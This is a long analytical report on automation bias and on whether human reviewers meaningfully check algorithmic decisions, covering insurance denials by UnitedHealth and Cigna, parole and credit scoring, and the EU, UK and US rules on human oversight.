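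The fault was also unusually easy to catch. A score counts as "wrong" here if it differs from what the tool would have calculated with the right data. A correctly calculated score can still be misleading about a particular family, and this study can't show how often screeners noticed that. Some mismatches also arose because information about the adults in a case changed after the call, so the recalculated score may reflect facts that nobody knew at the time.

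This difference may explain why the screeners did better than most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city. The screeners could notice that a score didn't fit the family's records. The judges were mostly trying to predict behaviour better than a formula that had the right data, and people tend to be bad at that. A check is more likely to help if the reviewer has correct information that the system lacks.

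In Maryland, people also sometimes made mistakes when calculating the sentence that official guidelines recommended. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study which found that judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too low for violent offences. In Allegheny County, by contrast, screeners showed little sign of recognising when a score was too high, outside the highest range of scores. Such errors could expose a family to a needless investigation.

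### Louisiana's parole rule

All these officials could reject the score, but Louisiana's parole board no longer can for many prisoners seeking parole. ProPublica reported in 2025 on the state's use of TIGER, software that rates a prisoner's risk of reoffending. Under a law that took effect in 2024, only prisoners with a low rating can ask the board for release. One man, aged 70 and nearly blind, lost his eligibility because the software rated him a moderate risk.

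A parole board might have agreed with his rating or dismissed it as absurd, but the law prevents the board from considering his case. For prisoners like him, TIGER is no longer advisory, because its output takes effect without anyone adopting it. The board can still correct a rating that is too low by refusing parole, but it never sees prisoners whose ratings are too high.

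## Insurance reviewers and the algorithms they work with

American health insurers use software to help decide which care to pay for, but at least formally, a doctor makes the decision to refuse it. Patients have sued UnitedHealth and Cigna, two of the largest insurers, arguing that the doctors' part is a formality. No court has yet ruled on whether that is true, and much of the evidence comes from allegations and denials in the two sides' filings, which remain untested at trial.

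### How nH Predict estimates a patient's stay

Medicare is the public insurance programme mainly for Americans aged 65 and over. More than half of the people in it have chosen Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits. After leaving hospital, some of them need weeks of nursing and physical therapy in a skilled nursing facility. The insurer usually decides before admission whether to pay for this care, and reviews that decision during the stay.

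A company called naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, has handled many of these decisions for UnitedHealth's insurance arm, UnitedHealthcare, since July 2019. According to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), naviHealth's software, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients to estimate how long the patient will stay and when they will leave. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) adds that the tool estimates how much function the patient could regain, how much therapy and help at home they will need, and whether they might have to return to hospital.

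Even an accurate estimate would be a bad payment cutoff. Suppose five similar patients need 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 days of care. An estimate of 20 days matches their average, but an insurer that treated it as a limit would stop paying too early for two of them.

UnitedHealth says two groups of staff handle patients' cases. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, deal with the patient and the facility, and can approve care. If a coordinator can't tell whether care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians and the only people who can deny coverage. UnitedHealth says the directors assess each patient individually under Medicare's criteria, without relying on nH Predict.

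The company calls nH Predict a care support tool that helps coordinators prepare for a patient's return home, for example by ordering safety equipment in time. But it acknowledges that coordinators also use the tool to help choose when to review whether a patient still needs care. At each review, the coordinator collects records from the facility and either authorises more days or refers the case to a physician. A low estimate could therefore bring a patient closer to a denial even if the physician never sees the estimate. UnitedHealth says coordinators remain responsible for the schedule and use their own clinical judgement.

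### The 1% target

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for his care in a nursing facility from 1 to 20 July, then told him more days were not medically necessary. His physical therapist's notes still recorded weakness and reduced mobility, according to the complaint. His family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month to keep him there until he died a year later. The plaintiffs allege that nH Predict determined when the payments stopped. UnitedHealth denies this.

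They also allege that the company left its staff little room to disagree with the tool. Citing the health news outlet STAT, they say UnitedHealth set targets to keep nursing-facility stays within 1% of the days nH Predict projected, and disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, attributes the target to naviHealth's internal documents for 2023. The target's effect on any particular patient remains an allegation.

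For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to every patient, it would have left almost no extra time for those who recovered slowly. A target for the average stay would have been looser, since one patient's extra days could offset another's early departure. Even then, staff could not have corrected estimates that were too short on average without missing the target.

If, to avoid discipline, coordinators followed estimates they doubted, the insurer would have decided how far its staff should defer to the tool. UnitedHealth has agreed to hand over documents to show that medical directors' pay does not depend on how many requests they approve or deny. It resisted disclosing how it measured coordinators' performance, arguing that coordinators cannot deny anything. But coordinators influence which cases reach a physician, and when.

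The company's records could settle much of this. If nH Predict had little influence, coverage should end at times that follow from patients' medical records. If staff treated the estimate as a limit, coverage would end on or near the projected date far more often than the medical records could explain. Data on how often medical directors approve care in the cases that coordinators refer would also help, although a low figure could mean that coordinators refer only weak cases.

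### Denial rates with and without the tool

In October 2024, staff of a Senate subcommittee reported, using data from the company, that UnitedHealthcare had denied 10.9% of requests for post-acute care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. UnitedHealth replied that the report misrepresented its practices and ignored federal criteria that call for closer scrutiny of this kind of care.

The rise does not show the effect of nH Predict. UnitedHealthcare had used the tool since July 2019, so the 2020 figure does not predate it. The totals also include requests for inpatient rehabilitation facilities and long-term care hospitals, which treat patients with greater needs. UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict for either, and the magistrate judge accepted its evidence on this point in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026).

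UnitedHealth says that coordinators have not used nH Predict in any part of their pre-admission reviews since May 2023, which allows a rough test of the tool's effect. If it had been causing many of those denials, the rate should have fallen afterwards, other things being equal. In a July 2026 letter to UnitedHealthcare, two senators on the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) gave the company's denial rate for admission to skilled nursing facilities as 12.6% in 2022 and 12.9% in June 2024. The tool may never have mattered much for these decisions, or staff may have learned to expect short stays and kept making decisions on that basis without it. Changes in patients or policy could also have hidden an effect, and a single month is little to base a comparison on.

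Two reports from the US health department's inspector general, published in June 2026, also suggest that the tool is not the only cause. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers 19 insurers in June 2024. naviHealth, which also works for other insurers, processed half of the requests these 19 received for admission to skilled nursing facilities. It denied 14% of the requests it processed, compared with 11% for insurers that processed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors.

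Denial rates at naviHealth were far higher for the facilities where UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict. According to *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* from Becker's, naviHealth denied 68% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation and 73% of those for long-term care hospitals. Such care costs more, and insurers generally deny it more often. Still, if UnitedHealth is right about where it uses the tool, naviHealth's reviewers issued most of these denials without an estimate from nH Predict.

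Other software may have influenced them. The senators wrote that the earlier investigation had covered several predictive technologies and had documented ways insurers' employees "may have been pressured" to follow a machine's recommendations. The insurers all maintained that a human made every final denial, which could be true even if employees were pressured.

### The "90% error rate"

The plaintiffs say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, a figure that has spread widely online. They base it on a belief that insurers or judges reverse more than 90% of the denials that patients appeal. They also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. At those rates, if UnitedHealthcare issued 100,000 denials, about 200 patients would appeal and about 180 would win. The 90% figure would apply only to those 200 cases, and the error rate among the other 99,800 could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

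The patients who appeal are unlikely to be typical, because people are more likely to appeal if they have strong medical evidence or a relative who can handle the paperwork. Even if 90% of all denials were wrong, this would not be the tool's error rate. nH Predict estimates a number of days, so its error rate would depend on how many days' difference counts as an error. It would also have to include the estimates for patients whose care UnitedHealthcare approved.

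The plaintiffs won fewer than 90% of their own appeals. Darlene Buckner won hers, and Glennette Kell won one and lost another. Outside reviewers rejected Carol Clemens's appeals and several of Frank Perry's. These cases aren't representative either, because people who lose their appeals have more reason to sue.

The 0.2% is also unreliable here because the complaint takes it from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, not Medicare Advantage. According to Potter, patients appealed about 12% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2023, counting only requests for approval in advance. Appeals are therefore much more common than the plaintiffs suggest, but most patients still don't appeal.

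### A later check that few patients use

The inspector general's figures show how much this check corrects. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* gives the reversal rates for rehabilitation facilities and long-term care hospitals, and KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), from an American health policy research organisation, adds how often patients appealed. For every 1,000 requests, the rates work out as follows:

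| Type of facility | Denied | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Denials left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing | 120 | 22 | 21 | 99 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 540 | 167 | 72 | 468 |
| Long-term care hospital | 650 | 234 | 84 | 566 |

Patients appealed only 18% of denials for skilled nursing. Insurers reversed 95% of those they appealed, or about 17% of all skilled nursing denials. For the other two types of facility, insurers reversed about 13% of all denials.

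The number of errors left after appeals depends on how many of the unappealed denials were wrong. If none were, appeals caught every error. If they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 95% of skilled nursing denials were wrong and appeals caught only 18% of the errors. The share caught is probably between these extremes, and measuring it would require re-examining a random sample of unappealed denials.

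A reversal does not always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake. The insurer hears the first appeal, and if it refuses, an independent body hears the case. KFF points out that losing there would hurt the plan's quality rating, so an insurer that expects few appeals may prefer to reverse the denial itself. AHIP, the insurers' association, says that the inspector general ignored denials for missing documents and other administrative reasons. A reviewer may be right to deny an incomplete request even if the insurer rightly approves it once the documents arrive.

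These explanations would have to account for many cases. Insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's skilled nursing denials on appeal, and UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of its own. UnitedHealth says nH Predict had played no part in these decisions for a year. If that is correct, the denials are evidence of how naviHealth's human reviewers performed without the tool, and the reversal rate reflects worse on those reviewers, who are supposed to be the safeguard.

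Patients can be harmed even if they win an appeal. A first denial delayed care by five to six days on average, according to KFF. Buckner had triple bypass surgery in November 2023, and UnitedHealthcare refused to pay for her to recover in a rehabilitation or nursing facility. She won her appeal the day after a hospital worker filed it, but by then she had gone home and needed a new referral. She entered a nursing facility five days after the appeal and was back in hospital eight days later. She alleges that the delay worsened her condition.

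The inspector general's reports cover only decisions made before admission. Coordinators still use nH Predict in reviews during a stay, where an outside organisation hears appeals. Kell was in a nursing facility with metal pins holding her leg still when UnitedHealthcare first ended her coverage, in September 2023. She won her appeal on 27 September, but UnitedHealthcare had sent a second denial the day before. It notified her of another in early October. She appealed again and lost, although she alleges that she still could not walk. She paid about $10,000 herself.

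The outside reviewer's second decision could mean that UnitedHealthcare was right by October, or that this check failed too. But if an insurer can issue a new denial right after losing an appeal, a patient has to keep winning to stay in the facility. In their July 2026 letter, the senators asked UnitedHealthcare how many patients receive a notice ending their coverage, how many appeal and win, how many of those winners then receive another notice, and how long that notice takes to arrive. The answers would be more informative about nH Predict than the inspector general's figures, because they would cover the decisions in which staff still use it.

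### What the court in Minnesota has decided

Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims in February 2025 because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. The two remaining claims are based on the insurance contract. UnitedHealthcare said in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about care, and the court will consider whether the company kept that promise.

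In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. The company also has to provide records of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors, which could confirm or refute the allegation about the 1% target. The plaintiffs did not get the source code, the underlying data or the medical guidelines behind the tool.

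The order does not find that UnitedHealth did anything wrong. The magistrate judge did not decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions and left that question for later in the case. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, said that qualified physicians make these decisions, "not AI", according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* from Becker's.

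Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of all affected members, and set 6 December 2027 as the approximate date for the case to be ready for trial. William Hull, one of the plaintiffs, has died, and his lawyers asked in *Plaintiffs’ Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* (2026) to replace him with the executors of his estate.

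Even a trial may not reveal how many patients UnitedHealthcare wrongly refused. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026), filed in August, the plaintiffs argue that members paid too much for their insurance because they did not get the review process they had been promised. On this theory, the company could owe money to someone whose denial was medically correct, and the jury could decide who made the decisions without deciding whether they were right. UnitedHealth wants to add the defence that courts should not second-guess prices filed with a regulator.

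### Cigna's batches

Cigna's PxDx is much simpler than nH Predict. It flags claims where the diagnosis isn't one that Cigna accepts as a reason for the test or procedure. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time for all 300,000. The average allows for a few careful reviews, but not many, because spending two minutes on one claim in every hundred would have left no time for the other 99.

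Cigna responds that PxDx is simple sorting software, not AI, and that its reviews do not stop anyone from getting care because they take place after treatment. A patient may still have to pay the bill, however. Cigna may be right about the software, and a tool's complexity does affect how many errors it makes, but a doctor can rubber-stamp a simple list as easily as a neural network's output.

A rule that compares two codes can't recognise that a patient had an unusual reason for a test, or that a clinic entered the wrong diagnosis. A doctor could discover either by reading the patient's records, but not in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors must have caught almost none of these errors. Signing in batches would do little damage if the rule made few errors, but nobody has published an independent review of a sample of the denied claims, so the number of such errors is unknown.

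A hurried doctor or job counsellor can still decide to look more closely at one case. But in batch approval, the reported procedure was to sign once for many claims, so a doctor who wanted to examine each one would have had to go against it. An insurer also has less reason than a hospital to discover its reviewers' mistakes, because it keeps the money from a wrong denial unless the patient appeals, whereas a hospital gains little from a missed diagnosis.

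Patients have sued Cigna in a federal court in California, which dismissed some of their claims in 2025 and allowed others to continue. Potter reports that Cigna was still fighting the case in September 2026, and that Humana, another insurer that used nH Predict, faces a suit much like the one against UnitedHealth. The evidence for the speed of Cigna's reviews is reporting based on internal records. The court has yet to decide whether a doctor who signs a batch has made the decisions in it.

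## When the law treats advice as a decision

European courts and regulators have had to decide when a person's role in a decision is only a formality. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. EU data protection authorities wrote in 2017 guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*).

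A company therefore can't escape Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" on every output. It was less clear how the article applied when one company produced the output and another made the decision.

### A credit score that counted as a decision

SCHUFA, a German company, scores consumers on how likely they are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to businesses such as banks. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her what her score was and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights, calling them a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, so she went to a court in Wiesbaden, which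 referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision is solely automated, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect. In the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), the judges found that the score itself could meet all three conditions. They read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and software had produced that result without human help. For the third condition, they relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. They concluded that a score is an automated decision if the business receiving it "draws strongly" on it.

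They also pointed out that applicants could be left without an explanation if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. People subject to an automated decision have a right to meaningful information about the logic behind it. The bank generally could not provide this, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but would not have had to explain, because it would not have made a decision.

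The judges applied the "solely automated" condition to the calculation of the score, where no employee was involved. They considered the bank's behaviour only to establish how much the score mattered, and did not examine how carefully bank employees reviewed applications. A human decision at the end of the process therefore did not protect SCHUFA.

The finding about the banks is a kind of agreement rate, limited to low scores, so it is a poor test for rubber-stamping. It is a better test of who should have to explain the outcome, because an applicant whose score nearly always determines that outcome needs to know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

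### Objections and later cases

Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks use it. The same score could therefore be a decision when SCHUFA sends it to a bank that almost always follows it, and only information when it goes to a bank that often doesn't. The lawyer Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency must comply as well as the lender. But an agency may not know how each of its customers uses its scores.

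A commentary on Mondaq, a legal news site, points out a related problem, which is that the exact meaning of "draws strongly" is unclear. A bank that refuses 99% of low scorers surely draws strongly on the score, but the judgment gives no threshold, and the case of a bank that refuses 70% could be argued either way. The CJEU also did not decide whether SCHUFA had broken the law. The law firm Michalsons notes that it left the Wiesbaden court to determine whether German law validly authorises this kind of scoring.

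Later rulings have mostly clarified what people can find out. According to Rijo, the CJEU ruled in February 2025 that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to someone's data. A company that considers these a trade secret has to put that claim before an authority or court, and can't simply refuse to answer, as SCHUFA had done. In May 2025 an Austrian court applied this ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation. An explanation can help someone spot a wrong entry in their data, but only after the decision.

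The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty so far for automated decisions, over its treatment of drivers between 2018 and 2022 (EDPB, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). Uber's software automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer reviews, and permanently removed those whose reviews stayed low. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, calls the fine the second largest ever under European privacy law. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed. Because the authority found that these decisions were fully automated, the case does not show how it would treat a company whose staff approved every suspension without reviewing it.

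The European Commission has proposed to loosen Article 22. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the proposal would replace a right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of circumstances that permit them. It would also let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. EU data protection bodies want to keep the prohibition. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that a compromise draft among the member states appears to have dropped the change.

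### The British rule on meaningful human involvement

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, and replaced it on 5 February 2026. Under the new rule, a decision is solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it. Organisations may now make most such decisions, even significant ones, if they tell people about them and let people make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

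The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the rule on 31 March 2026. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), it expects a reviewer to:

- review the decision at a point where this can actually affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
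- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer must do this for every decision about a person. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions would still be solely automated. People who only designed the system or only type in the data don't count as reviewers. The Polish counsellors would not have met this standard by entering an unemployed person's answers, but their power to change the profile might have helped if they had seriously considered using it.

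The organisation should also record how the human was involved. This could matter a great deal if the record-keeping applies equally to reviewers who agree with the system, which the Polish rule on written justifications does not.

The guidance does not appear to be final. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2026) reported that the consultation would close on 29 May and that the ICO expected to finish in the summer. But the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The guidance will also inform a planned statutory code of practice on the subject, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

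### Job applicants whom nobody looked at

During 2025, the ICO contacted 37 employers it thought were probably using automated recruitment tools. It met 16 of them by video and corresponded with the other 21, and some demonstrated their software. Most thought the rules on automated decisions did not apply to them, but the *Introduction* to the ICO's report states that 16 of the 37 were likely to be making such decisions. All 16 of those employers agreed to act on the ICO's recommendations.

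The employers argued that their tools only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose who advanced. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a tool that rates applicants red, amber or green. A hiring manager was trained to review every score, but in practice concentrated on the green applicants, looked at some of the amber ones and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers these rejections solely automated, even though a person clicked the button.

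A manager can therefore review some applicants properly and rubber-stamp others in the same round of hiring. Suppose a tool rates 100 applicants green and 900 red. The manager carefully reads the green applications, turns down 60 of them and rejects all the red ones unread. The override rate is 6%, and the manager may have caught many applicants whom the tool had rated too highly. But if 50 of the red applicants deserved an interview, the manager has missed all of them, and they are unlikely to find out that nobody read their applications.

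The finding that 16 of 37 employers were probably automating decisions can't be applied to British employers in general, because the ICO chose companies that already seemed likely to do so. According to the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, the evidence came from voluntary conversations, not an audit or investigation. Employers may have described their process as more careful than it was. But the ICO also inferred what managers did from this evidence, without watching them work or re-examining rejected applications, so it could not say how many rejections were wrong.

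These employers can now either have someone properly consider every applicant, or accept that they are making automated decisions and provide the safeguards. The first option can be expensive. Spending five minutes on each of 2,000 applications would take about 167 hours, or more than four weeks of full-time work, which would remove much of the reason for buying the tool. Many employers will probably prefer the second option.

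That would be more honest, but it moves the human check to after the decision. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement, which comes before a decision takes effect, from human intervention, which someone can request afterwards. As with insurance appeals, the later check helps only people who ask for it. A patient who loses coverage knows what their doctor recommended, but a rejected applicant usually can't tell whether the score was wrong or other applicants were better.

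### The AI Act's warning about automation bias

The EU's AI Act places duties on the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, which it calls providers, and on those that use them. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limitations, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name, particularly when the system makes recommendations for decisions that people will make.

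In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier ask who has to counter this bias. Article 14 is mainly addressed to providers, but much of what causes people to defer to a system lies in the workplace, which the deployer (the organisation using the system) controls. A provider's warning about automation bias on every screen would achieve little if the deployer disciplined staff for departing from the system's estimates, as the plaintiffs allege UnitedHealth did. Another article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not require deployers to reduce automation bias.

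Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that authorities could easily enforce a duty to make people aware of a bias. Someone who understands automation bias may still accept a wrong recommendation, and it is hard to prove that the bias was the reason. They question whether the law should address the bias itself instead of awareness of it, and propose that the technical standards that accompany the Act should reflect current research on how people work with AI.

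Those standards are late, which is one reason the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives for changing the Act's timetable. Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in areas that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product safety law. The first group includes AI used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, and the second includes medical devices, according to the National Law Review. Until those dates, Article 14 does not require anyone to address automation bias.

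The same regulation weakened a more general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they only have to take measures to support its development.

### An American exemption that relies on the doctor

In 2016 the US Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or signals, so a tool that marks suspicious areas on mammograms would not qualify. Software that suggests diagnoses or treatments based on a patient's records can qualify only if it lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

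The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets this condition in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it revised in January 2026. It recommends that developers describe in plain language what the software is for, what data it needs, how its method works and how well it performed in testing. The software should also flag any relevant patient information that is missing. Software for urgent decisions does not meet the condition, because the clinician would not have time to review the basis for its recommendations.

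The 2026 version is more permissive than the 2022 version it replaced. Software previously had to offer the clinician a list of options, in general, to qualify. Now the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. A single recommendation is quicker to read than a list, but it gives the clinician less reason to consider alternatives.

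The exemption requires that clinicians be able to review the basis for the software's advice, but does not require anyone to find out whether they do. In the simulation of replies to patients, most physicians missed errors they were free to check. The condition also suits some software better than others. If a program applies a published guideline, a doctor can read the guideline and see whether it fits the patient. A language model's reasons for a diagnosis may be plausible without accurately describing how the model produced it. A doctor can still check those reasons against the patient's records and the medical literature, which may be enough to catch an error but takes longer.

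A good argument for the exemption is that doctors have always used textbooks and reference works that no regulator approved, and requiring approval for every program that organises the same information would delay useful tools. But the exemption is beneficial only if the doctor's check replaces the regulator's. If a tool is often wrong and doctors seldom notice, patients lose the protection of both.

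### Whether a regulator can recognise a token review

Some parts of meaningful involvement are easy to inspect. A regulator can read job descriptions to see whether reviewers may overrule the system, training materials to see what they were taught about it, and computer logs to see whether a manager ever opened the rejected applications. Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per claim would be strong evidence of a token review under any of these standards.

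It is much harder to tell whether someone who spent two minutes on a file thought about it. In 2019 the ICO warned that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with the system *and* could not demonstrate that they had genuinely assessed its outputs (Data Protection Report, 2019). This is better than relying on the agreement rate alone, but reviewers can produce the evidence without assessing the outputs, for example by pasting the same sentence into every file.

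Even a genuine review may not stop errors. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city would probably pass any test of meaningful involvement, yet most did no better than chance when they overruled the risk score. None of the European, British or American rules requires an organisation to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch.

Rules like these can also encourage organisations to add a token reviewer. If a human click takes a decision outside Article 22, a company has a reason to add the click, but little reason to add a fuller review unless it expects someone to investigate. Most of the employers the ICO contacted argued that the rules did not apply to them because a manager was involved. This doesn't prove that the law led them to involve a manager, because many would have done so anyway. The incentive should be weaker in the UK since February 2026, because an employer that admits to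 automating decisions now usually has to provide safeguards rather than stop automating them.

The SCHUFA test could also tempt a bank to approve a few low scorers at random, to show that it did not draw strongly on the score. The bank would then follow the score less often but would hardly catch any more errors.

Regulators will soon have more experience with such cases. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*, published in December 2026, reports that European data protection authorities have chosen automated decisions in recruitment for their joint enforcement action in 2027. The authorities would learn most by having experienced recruiters assess a random sample of rejected applications without seeing the AI's scores.

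### Green's critique of human oversight

Ben Green makes a more fundamental objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Some prohibit solely automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require that the human's contribution be meaningful. Green argues that all of them rely on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively, which the evidence suggests they mostly cannot do, because they tend to follow wrong advice and overrule good advice.

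Green thinks that policies requiring human oversight can do more harm than having none. The promise of oversight can make a faulty algorithm seem safe, so an agency may adopt one that the public would otherwise reject. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame the official who approved the output. Green would instead require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency would need approval before using the algorithm.

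Some later scholars accept much of the evidence but are less pessimistic about oversight. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of AI* (2023), Laux treats the fallibility of overseers as something to plan for, as democracies do with officials. Institutions can limit how much depends on any one overseer, make overseers justify their decisions and have others scrutinise them. This approach is compatible with Green's proposal, though it leaves more room for individual reviewers.

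Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that people can have roles besides correcting errors, such as taking responsibility, treating someone with dignity or slowing a process down. They want lawmakers to specify the intended role, since someone well suited to listening to an applicant may struggle to find a fault in a formula. This answers part of Green's objection, but it does not help when the law relies on the reviewer to stop errors, as the FDA's exemption does.

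The best empirical reply to Green comes from Allegheny County's child-welfare screeners, who had information that the faulty tool lacked and often investigated even when the displayed score was wrongly low. Green's general conclusion is therefore too strong for some jobs, but his remedy would work well in Allegheny County, because the county could have used those results to justify keeping the screeners' discretion. An agency without such evidence would have to test its reviewers first. The body that approves the system could also rubber-stamp the agency's evidence, but it would review one system in public and have more time for it than an official has for each of a thousand cases.

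## Why reviewers stop checking, and what makes them check

A law requiring a person to review AI advice can't make them look for errors. Looking takes time and attention, and reviewers often gain little from it.

### Attention and rare errors

Psychologists studied this problem in simulated cockpits long before language models existed. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, volunteers monitored a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. The volunteers without the aid did better. Those with the aid missed events it failed to flag and followed its wrong recommendations even when accurate instruments contradicted them.

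Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed such research in 2010 and attributed both mistakes to attention. People with several tasks pay less attention to the ones an aid seems to be handling well. This is often a sensible use of their time, but it means nobody is watching when the aid fails. They found automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. The physicians who followed planted errors despite a 20-hour course on AI fit that conclusion.

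AI agents carry out many steps on their own and regularly ask the user for permission to continue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a similar problem here, "approval fatigue", in which users who keep approving these requests stop paying close attention to them.

Rare errors are also harder to spot. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images for a target were much more likely to miss it if it seldom appeared. Rarity also weakens the incentive to check. If a full check takes 45 minutes and one output in ten is wrong, a reviewer who checks everything comes across an error about every 7.5 hours. If one in a thousand is wrong, that rises to about 750 hours, or several months of work.

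An employer who paid a bonus for each error found would need a bonus a hundred times larger in the second case to reward an hour of checking equally well. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that similarly concludes that motivating people to oversee AI can become more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable.

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* includes a formal model in which a better system can produce worse results once people relax. For example, if a system is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, 4% of outputs are wrong when they take effect. If a new version halves the error rate but reviewers catch only 10% of the errors, the figure rises to 4.5%. But if the new version is wrong only 1% of the time, fewer errors get through even if nobody checks.

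### How long a full check takes

Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes. An AI system drafts it in one minute, and a full check of the draft takes 45. The total is 46 minutes, so the tool saves 14 minutes, or 23%. Someone who skips the check saves 59 minutes, or 98%. The employer immediately sees the time saved but may never learn about the errors that got through.

The workload then determines how much checking is possible. In an eight-hour day without breaks, the time left for each check would be:

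| Tasks per day | Minutes per task | Minutes left for checking | Share of a full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48 | 47 | All of it |
| 16 | 30 | 29 | 64% |
| 24 | 20 | 19 | 42% |

An employer that buys the tool to double output from 8 tasks a day to 16 leaves reviewers no time to check every draft fully, even if its policy requires human review.

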